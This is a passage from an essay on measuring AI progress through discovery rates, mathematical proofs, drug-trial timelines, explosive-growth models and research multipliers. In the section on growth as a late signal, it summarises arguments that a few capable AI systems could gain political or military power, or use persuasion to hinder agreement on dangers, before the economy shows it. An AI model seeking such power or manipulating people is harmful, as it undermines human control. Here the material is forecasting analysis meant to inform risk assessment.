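METR offers four possible explanations for these differences. One is that people spent more on running AI models to look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million worth of access to Mythos Preview for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Fear of AI-assisted attacks may also have led companies to pay for more searches by ordinary methods. That would help explain why Microsoft disclosed flaws at 2.5 times its earlier pace while linking only 1.3% of them to AI, although staff may also not credit AI when it helped.

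If spending is the main cause, a discovery rate measures effort as well as ability. A company could double its discoveries by running the same model twice as much, at least until it had found the easy ones. Discoveries per dollar would be more informative, but METR's series don't include spending. Spending is also a weaker explanation for discoveries in algorithms. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported new records on all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computation. METR asks why there aren't many more records if they take so little computation.

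AI may instead be better suited to some kinds of discovery than to others. A program can test whether an attack works, which makes it easy to train models on the task and to discard failed attempts. Automatic testing can't be the whole explanation, because Stockfish's developers can also test changes automatically. Their program has been tuned for years, so the remaining improvements may be rarer than flaws in code that nobody had searched as thoroughly. If ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues showed for other fields, a steady gain of 50 points a year could even have required growing research effort.

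Secrecy is a third explanation. AI companies have good reason to hide methods that make their own models cheaper to train or run, and the few they have announced suggest that more exist. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve sped up one important calculation by 23%, which cut the training time of a Gemini model by 1%. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped make text generation more than 15% more efficient. But secrecy can't explain Stockfish, whose code is public and whose developers have nothing to gain from hiding improvements.

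Poor data could also flatten a series and hide an acceleration, and may do so in mathematics, where dates are unreliable. It is unlikely to explain the Stockfish result, since Stockfish has some of the best data in the survey. Spending and differences in difficulty therefore seem to be more important explanations for the public series, but METR's data can't separate their effects.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

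METR finished its survey just before the most important results. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven problems and offered $1 million for solving each. By August 2026 mathematicians had solved only the Poincaré conjecture, so METR called the series too sparse to use. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to another, proving that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can produce infinite speeds. A mathematician in Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* compared the result to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that on November 20 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude had failed to prove in the summer.

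The institute's list had one solution in 26 years, then two more in less than 11 weeks. At the old rate, the chance of two solutions in any period of that length is about one in 30,000. One solution is a very poor basis for estimating the old rate, and picking out the busiest 11 weeks exaggerates the contrast. But even if the true rate had been three times as high, the chance would be only about one in 4,000. These solutions leave little doubt that mathematics has sped up, though the list is too short to show by how much.

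Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists work by OpenAI's Astra model in areas from high-dimensional geometry to cryptography. On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Computers had checked complete proofs for 42%. The work included solutions to 90 of the 500 open problems that an AI ranked as the most important in mathematics, and at least three results good enough that they might win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject.

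OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems that mathematicians had accumulated over decades, and the model solved or partly solved 9% of them. Because the problems came from this backlog, the release doesn't establish a lasting rate of 372 discoveries a day. When a much better model first appears, it can quickly solve all the problems within its reach. After that, the rate depends on how quickly models improve and how quickly people pose new problems. The same may be true of vulnerabilities, since old code contains a limited number of flaws. Giving the remaining problems to each new model and recording how many it solves would be a better test of the lasting rate.

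Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician quoted in METR's survey, expected in August that 99% of current questions would have solutions by the end of 2026. In early October, about 94% of the questions on OpenAI's own list still lacked a full solution. Naskręcki also predicted that people would understand few of the new proofs. If that happens, a count of theorems will rise much faster than mathematicians' knowledge.

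The autumn results also provide the first rough figures for cost. Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result took as much computation as about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the cost per result including failures was about 11 times higher, or $1,100 to $11,000. That is cheap compared with a mathematician's salary for the months a hard problem might take. The Navier–Stokes proof needed far more computation. Awan (2026) notes in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, which is equivalent to one agent running continuously for a century.

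These costs help answer METR's question about spending. Large budgets probably helped OpenAI solve Navier–Stokes when it did, but an average of three hours per result is too little for spending alone to explain the October release. The models must also have become much better at mathematics.

AI's share of the credit is less clear. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If people were already close to a solution, AI brought the discovery forward by less than the result's fame suggests. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October results, so outsiders can't tell how much expert guidance the others needed. METR points out that a simple prompt can hide expertise, because someone chose the problem, trained the model and checked the answer.

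### Marginal returns to intelligence

Mathematicians don't need laboratories, and computers can check their finished proofs, but most other sciences lack both advantages. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to estimate how fast those sciences could advance with AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. In his scenario, companies could run millions of copies of such a system, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

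Amodei borrowed an idea from economics, the marginal return, which is the extra output from a little more of one input while the others stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. In the same way, the marginal return to intelligence is how much being smarter helps with a task, and it falls when something else is scarce. Amodei listed five things that could limit it:

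- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow so fast that even vastly better calculation extends a forecast only slightly.
- Constraints from people, such as laws on clinical trials and reluctance to change habits.
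- Physical laws, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed for computation.

Despite these limits, Amodei predicted that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly forecasts a century of technological progress in a decade. Both forecasts imply that progress would be about ten times faster. A million AI copies working at ten times human speed would do the thinking of at least ten million scientists, so Amodei was assuming that most of this extra intelligence would add very little.

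The argument that AI could speed up discovery as much as tenfold depends on a small number of major discoveries. Amodei estimated that biologists make about one a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries account for more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

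This evidence is suggestive but weaker than it looks. Scientists who make one major discovery tend to get more money, staff and equipment, which would help them make another even if they were no smarter than their rivals. CRISPR's potential is also obvious only in hindsight. In the 1980s it was one of many odd facts about bacteria, and investigating them all would have taken a huge number of experiments.

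Amodei doubted that the multiplier could reach 100 within a single year because some experiments have to follow others. Yet Amodei was open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which would be at least as fast on average. A simple formula shows why these views are compatible:

years needed = fixed delay + years of work at the old pace / speed-up

Suppose a chain of essential experiments takes four years however clever the scientists are, and everything else goes 200 times faster. A century of progress then takes 4.5 years, for a multiplier of 22, and no amount of intelligence could reduce that to less than four years. A thousand years of progress takes nine years, for a multiplier of 111, if the essential experiments still take four years. A multiplier for laboratory science therefore depends on the length of the period it covers, and is lowest soon after the AI arrives.

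### Rentosertib's timetable

Drug development shows how large the fixed delay can be. Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a treatment for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and to identify the protein that the drug blocks. In its announcement of the final stage of testing, Insilico Medicine (2026) stated that the company takes 12 to 18 months on average to find a drug candidate ready for formal safety testing, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years. After that point, its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters, "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

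The final stage is a Phase 3 trial, which tests whether a drug works in a larger group of patients. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, gives the company's plan. Half of a drug's path to patients can lie in stages like these:

| Stage | Planned end | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolling 320 patients, from September 2026 | November 2028 | 26 months |
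| Treating the last patient for 52 weeks | November 2029 | 12 months |
| Producing the first results | December 2029 | 1 month |
| Preparing the application for approval | March 2030 | 3 months |
| Waiting for the regulator's decision | September 2030 | 6 months |

Insilico identified the protein at the end of 2019, so the whole process will take nearly 11 years if everything goes to plan. If Insilico's averages hold for rentosertib, AI saved between one and three years. Without AI, the process would have taken about 12 to 14 years, so the drug would reach patients 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. Amdahl's law applies here too, since even if AI had found the candidate instantly, that would have saved only another 12 to 18 months.

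The table also shows that only the 12 months of treatment depend on biology, meaning how the disease and the drug behave. Enrolment takes more than twice as long, because the company expects to recruit patients through about 50 hospitals and clinics, each finding about one patient every four months. More sites could shorten this stage, but each costs money and the disease is uncommon.

### Faster ways to test

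Amodei expected AI to weaken many of these limits over time, mainly by reducing how much testing a discovery needs. He attributed much of the slowness of trials to drugs that barely work. A trial has to be large to distinguish a small benefit from chance. In the usual statistical formula, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. If rentosertib's trial needed 80 patients instead of 320, the same sites could enrol them in 6.5 months, and the four-year plan would shrink to less than two and a half years. Treatment would still take a year, and regulators might want more patients to look for rare side effects.

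Amodei's fastest example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. They worked very well, but governments also paid heavily for speed, and the disease was spreading fast enough to test them quickly. A drug for a slow, rare disease might work as well, but it would lack the other two advantages.

Choosing experiments better could save time without making any single experiment faster. A project with ten six-month rounds of tests takes five years. If scientists learned enough from each round to need five rounds instead of ten, it would take two and a half years. Insilico plans to learn more from its trial in a similar way, by collecting data on patients' proteins, partly to find out which other diseases the drug might treat. AI research, where an experiment may take hours, is an easier place to test how much AI can improve such choices.

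Running trials in parallel raises the discovery rate without shortening the wait for any one discovery. A company that runs one four-year trial at a time can complete one every four years. With 40 under way, it can complete ten a year, a 40-fold increase, but the extra results would start to arrive only after four years. Forty trials the size of rentosertib's would also need 12,800 patients. Insilico has named 31 drug candidates, but only 13 had permission for human trials by July 2026, and rentosertib was the first to reach Phase 3.

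Robots can do something similar for chemistry, but they make compounds much more slowly than AI predicts them. At the pace of its first 17 days, the A-Lab would make about 880 compounds a year. It would need more than 430 years to make the 380,000 crystals that GNoME predicted to be stable, and a hundred such laboratories would need more than four years. It makes more sense to have AI choose the few thousand most worth making, but this again depends on how good its choices are.

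Simulation could save the most time, because an accurate enough model of the human body would let researchers reject bad drugs without testing them on people. Amodei thought this would matter most for drugs against ageing, whose effects on lifespan might otherwise take decades to measure. But researchers can trust a simulation only after comparing its predictions with what happens in people. For ageing, the first comparison could also take decades, unless researchers find an early sign, such as a change in the blood, that reliably predicts how long people will live.

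## Economic growth rates

A discovery affects the economy only after people turn it into something useful, produce it and sell it. Growth measures cover this whole process. They track the inflation-adjusted growth of either gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, or gross world product, the total for all countries. An AI company could double the speed of its research and still leave these figures almost unchanged.

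### Transformative AI, explosive growth and the doubling test

The best-known growth milestone began without a number. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was about to make AI risk a priority and is now called Coefficient Giving. Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

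- It can do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, for example as a technology for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

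The conditions on science and jobs describe abilities, so AI could meet them even if laws or habits kept it from changing anything. Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who came across the short definition misunderstood it. Cotra later used "transformative AI" to mean AI that makes gross world product grow by about 20 to 30% a year, which is easier to check.

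Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, took the top of that range as the threshold for "explosive growth". World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, so explosive growth is roughly ten times faster. The time that output takes to double is

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + growth rate)

which gives 23 years at 3% and 2.6 years at 30%. The faster pace would have to include putting inventions to use as well as making them. Electrification took about 70 years in Britain and the United States, and at ten times the speed it would have taken seven.

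In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test of how abruptly growth speeds up. AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, quotes it as a definition of "slow takeoff". Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, output should double in eight years before it doubles in two.

| Yearly growth | Time to double | Significance |
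|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | World average since 1900 |
| 9% | 8 years | Comes before 41% growth in a slow takeoff |
| 19% | 4 years | Comes before 100% growth in a slow takeoff |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Explosive growth |
| 41% | 2 years | Ten years of it would make output 32 times as large |
| 100% | 1 year | End point of Christiano's test |

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) turns the test into a ratio between each doubling time and the next. If output takes 24 years to double and then eight years to double again, the ratio is 3. Davidson calls ratios of 2 or less slow and ratios of 4 or more fast. In data going back to 5000 BC, the highest ratio was 2.7, for the doubling that ended in 1870. However, AI Impacts found a possible ratio above 4 around the agricultural revolution. Davidson's best guess was that advanced AI would bring a couple of ratios of 3 or 4.

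*A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses simple arithmetic to show that a takeoff that counts as slow can still be very fast. Suppose AI can replace people at everything, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table adds the assumptions that human output grows 3% a year and is 100 in the year when AI output catches up with it.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year before |
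|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 89 | 1 | 90 | – |
| −3 | 92 | 4 | 95 | 6% |
| −2 | 94 | 11 | 105 | 11% |
| −1 | 97 | 33 | 130 | 24% |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 1 | 103 | 300 | 403 | 102% |

In this example, output more than doubles in the four years up to year 0 and doubles again in the next year, so it is a slow takeoff by Christiano's main condition, even though annual growth rises from 6% to 102% in four years. It fails the companion condition because output grows by only about 44% in the eight years before it first doubles in two. Anyone reporting the test's result should therefore specify which pair of doublings they used.

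### How AI could raise the growth rate

Most inventions raise the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate. If AI made every worker 20% more productive and then stopped improving, growth would speed up while companies adopted it, then return to its old rate.

In the usual models, the supply of workers limits growth because investment can't produce people. In Davidson's example, handing out a billion laptops would make many people more productive, but after ten billion, another billion would make little difference because nobody would be free to use them. In a Cobb-Douglas function where equipment has an exponent of 0.4, doubling the equipment alone raises output by only 32% (2^0.4), while doubling both equipment and workers doubles output.

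AI that could do any job would change this in three steps.

1. AI replaces labour. Companies can then buy workers just as they buy machines, so investment can double both at once.
2. Output buys more AI. Since returns to investment no longer diminish, growth can continue without new ideas or more people. Its rate is

   growth rate = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

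   where capital includes AI workers. Suppose a country invests 25% of its output, its capital is worth three years of output, and 5% of the capital wears out each year. It then grows by 3.3% a year (0.25/3 − 0.05).
3. Research speeds up. In this economy, better technology raises the growth rate permanently. If new ideas double the output from each unit of capital, growth rises to 11.7%, and if they double it again, growth rises to 28.3%. As the number of AI researchers grows with the economy, these doublings can also come faster.

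Cunningham and colleagues recount that in 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate in this way. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and others developed the case for explosive growth further in 2023.

Davidson's full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), draws on population history to explain how AI could accelerate growth. For thousands of years, new ideas such as better farming methods produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. World growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% soon after 1900. From about 1880, however, people in richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose. More output no longer led to more people, and growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady since. If output could buy AI systems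 that do research, more output would again lead to more ideas, which would raise output further.

This history is suggestive, but the early figures are very uncertain. Many economists instead attribute the acceleration to a one-off change around the industrial revolution, which gives less reason to expect another. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a curve to 12,000 years of data. The curve reaches infinite output by 2047, so it must stop fitting at some point. Davidson gave at least a 10% chance of explosive growth this century, and at least a 25% chance that growth would slow so much by 2100 that world output would take about 50 years to double.

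### Weak links

The argument for explosive growth depends on AI being able to replace people at nearly everything. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which AI can't do this for a long time. Every task in their model is essential, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links, hold back output.

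Computing is the best historical example for those who expect AI to raise growth only modestly. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Conversable Economist's summary of an essay by Jones, notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has for 150 years. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI that replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by only 19%.

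That figure depends heavily on the elasticity. The formula for the ceiling on research with fixed compute also applies here, if compute's share is replaced by the share of inputs that stay scarce. When that share is one half, an elasticity of 0.2 gives Jones's 19%, while an elasticity of 0.5 would double output. In Davidson's 2023 model, unlimited cognitive labour makes GDP about four times as large if physical capital and technology stay the same. Growth during the transition depends as much on how quickly the gain arrives as on its size. The table shows this growth per year, assuming the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year.

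| One-off gain from AI | Growth if it takes 20 years | Growth if it takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| Twice the output | 5.6% | 17% |
| Four times the output | 9.3% | 35% |

A limited gain can cause explosive growth for a few years if companies adopt AI quickly enough. Such a surge would meet Davidson's threshold without any lasting change in the growth rate.

A second example shows why automating most tasks may do little for growth. Imagine an economy with 100 equally essential tasks and an elasticity of 0.5. Machines do 80 of the tasks so cheaply that people spend only 10% of their money on them. The other 90% goes on the 20 tasks that people do. Each year machines get 30% more done, and people get 1% more done. Output in the first year is multiplied by

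1 / (0.1/1.3 + 0.9/1.01) ≈ 1.033

so the economy grows by 3.3%. As machine work gets cheaper, its share of spending shrinks, and growth falls to 1.9% in the fifth year and 1.3% in the tenth. By then machines get almost 14 times as much done, but the economy is only 22% larger.

The last few tasks make the biggest difference. If machines took over ten more tasks at the start, at the same cost as people, first-year growth would be 15%, rising to 30% if they took over all 20. These figures leave out the further gain from people moving to the remaining tasks. Growth depends on the share of spending that goes to fast-improving work, and this share can stay small until automation is almost complete.

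Jones and Tonetti find a similar pattern in US history. Machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. A company switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the gain comes only afterwards, as the machines keep improving. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the later growth in productivity would not have happened. They admit that one of their measurements is "heroic", because they used an AI research tool to estimate which tasks companies had automated each year.

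In a model where weak links limit economic growth, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. No real economy could have infinite income, but the projection shows that even this model allows explosive growth once the last weak links are gone.

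Critics think AI will remove these weak links sooner. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13% in 2040, but expects at least 30% by then because of earlier automation. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. Historical data can't settle the disagreement, because past machines each did a narrow range of tasks and people had to invent a new machine for almost every new task. An AI system that could learn new jobs by itself might automate tasks much faster, but it would still need land, energy and equipment for physical work.

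Health care and education may be especially persistent weak links. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that these services have been hard to make more efficient, and that cheaper televisions and food are poor substitutes for them. Health care and education have therefore taken a growing share of people's income and slowed overall growth.

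RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* gives results between these extremes. It simulates an economy with AI agents that work autonomously and another that uses AI only as a tool. Autonomous AI adds an average of 3.8 percentage points to yearly growth, with a median of 2.6, assuming developers have solved the problems of AI safety. That increase would be very large by historical standards but well short of explosive growth.

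The economist William Nordhaus looked in existing data for signs of an approaching explosion in economic growth. If machines were starting to replace labour throughout the economy, for example, productivity growth should be rising and capital should be taking a larger share of income. Most of his tests found no sign that an explosion was near.

Weak links make such tests harder to interpret. Jones and Tonetti explain that automation raises capital's share of income, but better machines lower it by making machine work cheaper. The share could therefore stay flat while machines took over more tasks. Productivity growth could also remain ordinary until late in the process, as it does in the example with 100 tasks.

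### Growth as a late signal

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *Takeoff Forecast*, argued that world output is a poor guide to how soon AI will become dangerous. In his view, the most important event is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Growth and the point of no return both depend on AI's abilities, but they may depend on different ones and follow them after different delays.

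To speed up the world economy, AI has to be cheap enough to do millions of jobs, and companies have to build factories, test products and displace established competitors. But a few very capable systems might be enough to gain political or military power, even if each cost a million dollars a day to run. Governments might also keep the best AI for themselves and off the market. AI might also do damage through persuasion, by making it harder for people to agree on what the dangers are.

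Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world economic growth did not clearly pick up until around 1850. Someone watching only world output would have missed a decisive shift in power. This one example shows that power can change hands without a surge in growth, but not how likely that is with AI, and Kokotajlo accepted that growth might come first.

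Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, reaches a related conclusion from weak links. Faster growth requires AI to automate almost all of them, but someone who wants to cause harm may need to break only one. An AI system that is superhuman at programming and little else might hardly affect GDP, yet it could help someone hack the financial system. Slow growth is therefore less reassuring to the extent that weak links explain it.

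Christiano disagrees about the likely order of events. He expects very powerful AI to come years before overwhelmingly powerful AI, and companies to use it widely enough to raise economic growth in the meantime. AI products may also spread faster than earlier technologies because companies can develop and release them quickly.

Even if Christiano is right, the warning could be short. In the table where AI output triples every year, growth of 6% might still look like a good year, because world growth averaged more than 5% over the five years to 1974. The first figure clearly above ordinary growth is 11%, which comes two years before AI produces as much as all human workers, and statisticians would need some months to publish it. Davidson (2023) accepts that economic signs may appear long after dangerous capabilities, and therefore mostly uses measures of capability.

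### What GDP leaves out

GDP also misses much of the benefit of free and new products. It counts what people pay, so a free chatbot adds little to it directly, however useful it is. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that used online choice experiments to estimate how much people would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The value to users was substantially greater than the companies' revenue. Similarly, if AI gave people several more decades of healthy life, GDP would count the sales of the treatments but not the value of the extra years.

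New products are hard to measure because statisticians have no earlier price to compare them with. Large price falls are also hard to measure. Suppose AI makes half of the goods in a fixed basket ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the rest unchanged. The basket then costs 55% of its original price, so the same income buys 1.8 times as much. If AI instead made those goods 10,000 times cheaper, an advance a thousand times larger, the same income would still buy only 2 times as much.

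This insensitivity is partly justified. People can use only so much of one thing, and they still have to pay for the other half of the basket, so a measure of total output should give little weight to more of a good that people already have enough of. But it also means that GDP can't track how far AI has advanced in the areas where it is strongest.

The case for using growth is that it is hard to fake. A company can train its models for a particular test, or report the result of whichever survey question gives the highest multiplier, but it can't make world output double in four years without a vast increase in real production, which would also appear in electricity use, trade and tax receipts. GDP also weights each use of AI by what people pay for it, so nobody has to decide in advance which tasks matter. Davidson adds that GDP correlates with military power, technological progress and a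 civilisation's capacity to produce things.

Davidson also thinks it would be fairly clear that AI had caused a jump in growth to 20 or 30%, because growth has been steady for so long and so few other technologies could speed it up. Smaller changes are much harder to attribute. Building a data centre adds to GDP as investment whether or not anyone later finds a good use for it, so a construction boom can raise growth by a few tenths of a percentage point before AI has made other businesses more productive.

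### Growth and research multipliers in 2026

AI has had little measured effect on output so far. Cunningham and colleagues describe its contribution to GDP as small compared with its measured capabilities. They cite a 2026 survey by Ivan Yotzov and others, in which nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. If both forecasts are right, their firms will need about 0.6% less labour.

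Economists' forecasts for the decade from 2024 are similarly modest. According to Jones and Tonetti, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Aghion and Simon Bunel, using different data and assumptions, estimated 0.7 points. Dividing growth with AI by growth without it, assumed to be 2% a year, allows a rough comparison with research multipliers.

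| Estimate | Addition to yearly growth | Growth multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 points | Less than 1.05 |
| Executives' productivity forecast | About 0.5 points | 1.2 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points | 1.35 |

METR estimated the pace of progress at Anthropic in the same year at about 2, and Kwa estimated researcher uplift there at 2.5. Technical workers in METR's survey estimated that the value of their own work had increased by a factor of 1.4 to 2. The low end of that range is a 40% gain, compared with the 1.4% that executives expect for their whole firms over three years.

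Part of this gap exists because software makes up only about 2% of the US economy, and AI research is only one of its uses. In a weak-links economy with an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. AI companies can still accelerate without a wider boom, because better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips.

AI may also be improving mostly at work that helps AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising a program, from the broad capabilities that raise output across the economy. The feedback that speeds up research requires only narrow capabilities. Progress could therefore accelerate in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, while AI improves much more slowly at messier work.

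Broad capabilities accelerate along with AI methods only if the strength of the feedback stays above 1 after adding a number for how the benefit of better methods changes as the methods improve. Suppose the strength is 1.2, but each doubling in the efficiency of methods makes further gains about 19% less useful for broad work. The number to add is then −0.3 (because 2^−0.3 ≈ 0.81), and the total is 0.9. With a total below 1, research accelerates but the broad capabilities that matter to most businesses don't.

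Faster research might not raise growth much even if it extended to every field. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that the share of inventors in the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth lagged. If ideas keep getting harder to find, some of the extra research that AI makes possible will be needed just to keep growth at 2%.

Delay probably explains part of the gap as well. Businesses have to reorganise before they benefit from a major technology, and reorganising can even slow growth at first. The executives surveyed in 2026 were describing three years in which most of the AI available was much weaker than the models Anthropic's researchers were using that autumn.

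Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what will happen next. In the example with 100 tasks, an economy with 80 automated tasks grows by about 3% a year, whether machines will take over the other 20 in a few years or in 50. The rate at which companies automate new tasks, weighted by spending on each task, would be a better early sign than GDP growth.

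## Whether these measures track intelligence

An economy can grow at its usual pace while AI improves enormously, and a company's research can speed up because the company bought chips. Cases like these suggest that outcome measures don't measure intelligence, or at least not intelligence alone. The argument has four steps:

1. A measure tracks intelligence if it moves when intelligence alone changes and holds still when only other inputs change.
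2. Outcome measures move when a company adds compute, runs more copies of its model or faces different rules, even if the model stays the same.
3. They may barely move when the model improves, if something else is holding back the work.
4. So outcome measures do not measure intelligence taken alone.

The conclusion follows if the three claims before it are true, but each of them faces a serious objection.

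### One model with ten times the chips

Greenblatt's formula, in which research progress equals labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45, shows how much compute can matter. Suppose AI does all the research at a company, and a new model gets twice as much done as the old one in the same time. If experiment compute stays the same, research goes about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.55).

Now suppose the company keeps the old model but gets ten times as many chips, both for running copies of the model and for experiments. Research would go less than ten times as fast, because some work has to happen in order, which makes extra copies less useful than extra speed. Redwood Research makes this point about human staff. A simple way to allow for this is to raise the number of copies to a power below 1. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use a power of about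 0.7 when a workforce grows from 800 to 4,000, and 0.3 when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000.

| Power applied to the number of copies | What ten times the copies are worth | Speed of research | Improvement in the model with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times the labour | 10 | 66 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 6.8 | 33 times |
| 0.3 | 2 times | 4.1 | 13 times |
| 0 | No gain | 2.8 | 6.6 times |

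Even if the extra copies contributed nothing, the extra experiments would make research 2.8 times as fast, far more than the company gained from a model twice as good. The company would need a model 6.6 times as productive to reach that speed with the old stock of chips. (The 66 and the 33 are beyond the 30-fold range in which Greenblatt trusts the formula.) Someone who saw only the research multipliers would think the company with the old model had the better AI.

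Institutions can have the same effect. With twice as many sites recruiting at the same rate, Insilico could enrol the patients for its rentosertib trial in 13 months instead of 26. The drug could then reach patients about a year sooner, with no change in the AI that designed it.

The claim that a better model may barely help is based on the limits set by scarce inputs, such as a fixed stock of chips or, in Amodei's example from biology, how fast cells grow.

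### Slow corporations

In a 2025 thought experiment, Greenblatt and Lifland challenge the idea that better AI would achieve little with a fixed amount of compute. They compare three imaginary AI companies, each with 10 million H100-years of computation. An H100-year is the work one Nvidia H100 chip does in a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do the research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
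| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at today's median | Today's mixture | All world-class |

SlowCorp has one week to plan, run and interpret as much computation as NormalCorp uses in a year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of a year to match SlowCorp's total progress. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is at least as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, so AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times as fast.

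AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human researcher and 50 times as fast. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to fall far behind today's companies but AutomatedCorp to be only slightly ahead of them has to explain why extra labour stops helping at about the amount those companies have.

One possible explanation is that companies already balance their spending on staff and chips. Similarly, a wheat farmer who lost 99% of their water would lose most of the crop, but one who got a hundred times as much water would gain little. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that research works like this, because the compute available to researchers has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and labour has remained useful throughout. Their argument is weaker if research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, as in Whitfill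 and Wu's second estimate, because that number may have hardly grown.

Losing labour also differs from gaining it because AI companies have built their methods around their present mixture of people and chips. SlowCorp would suffer partly because those methods didn't suit it. Greenblatt and Lifland also concede that people may do less than a fiftieth of a year's work in a week, since they need time to get started on a project.

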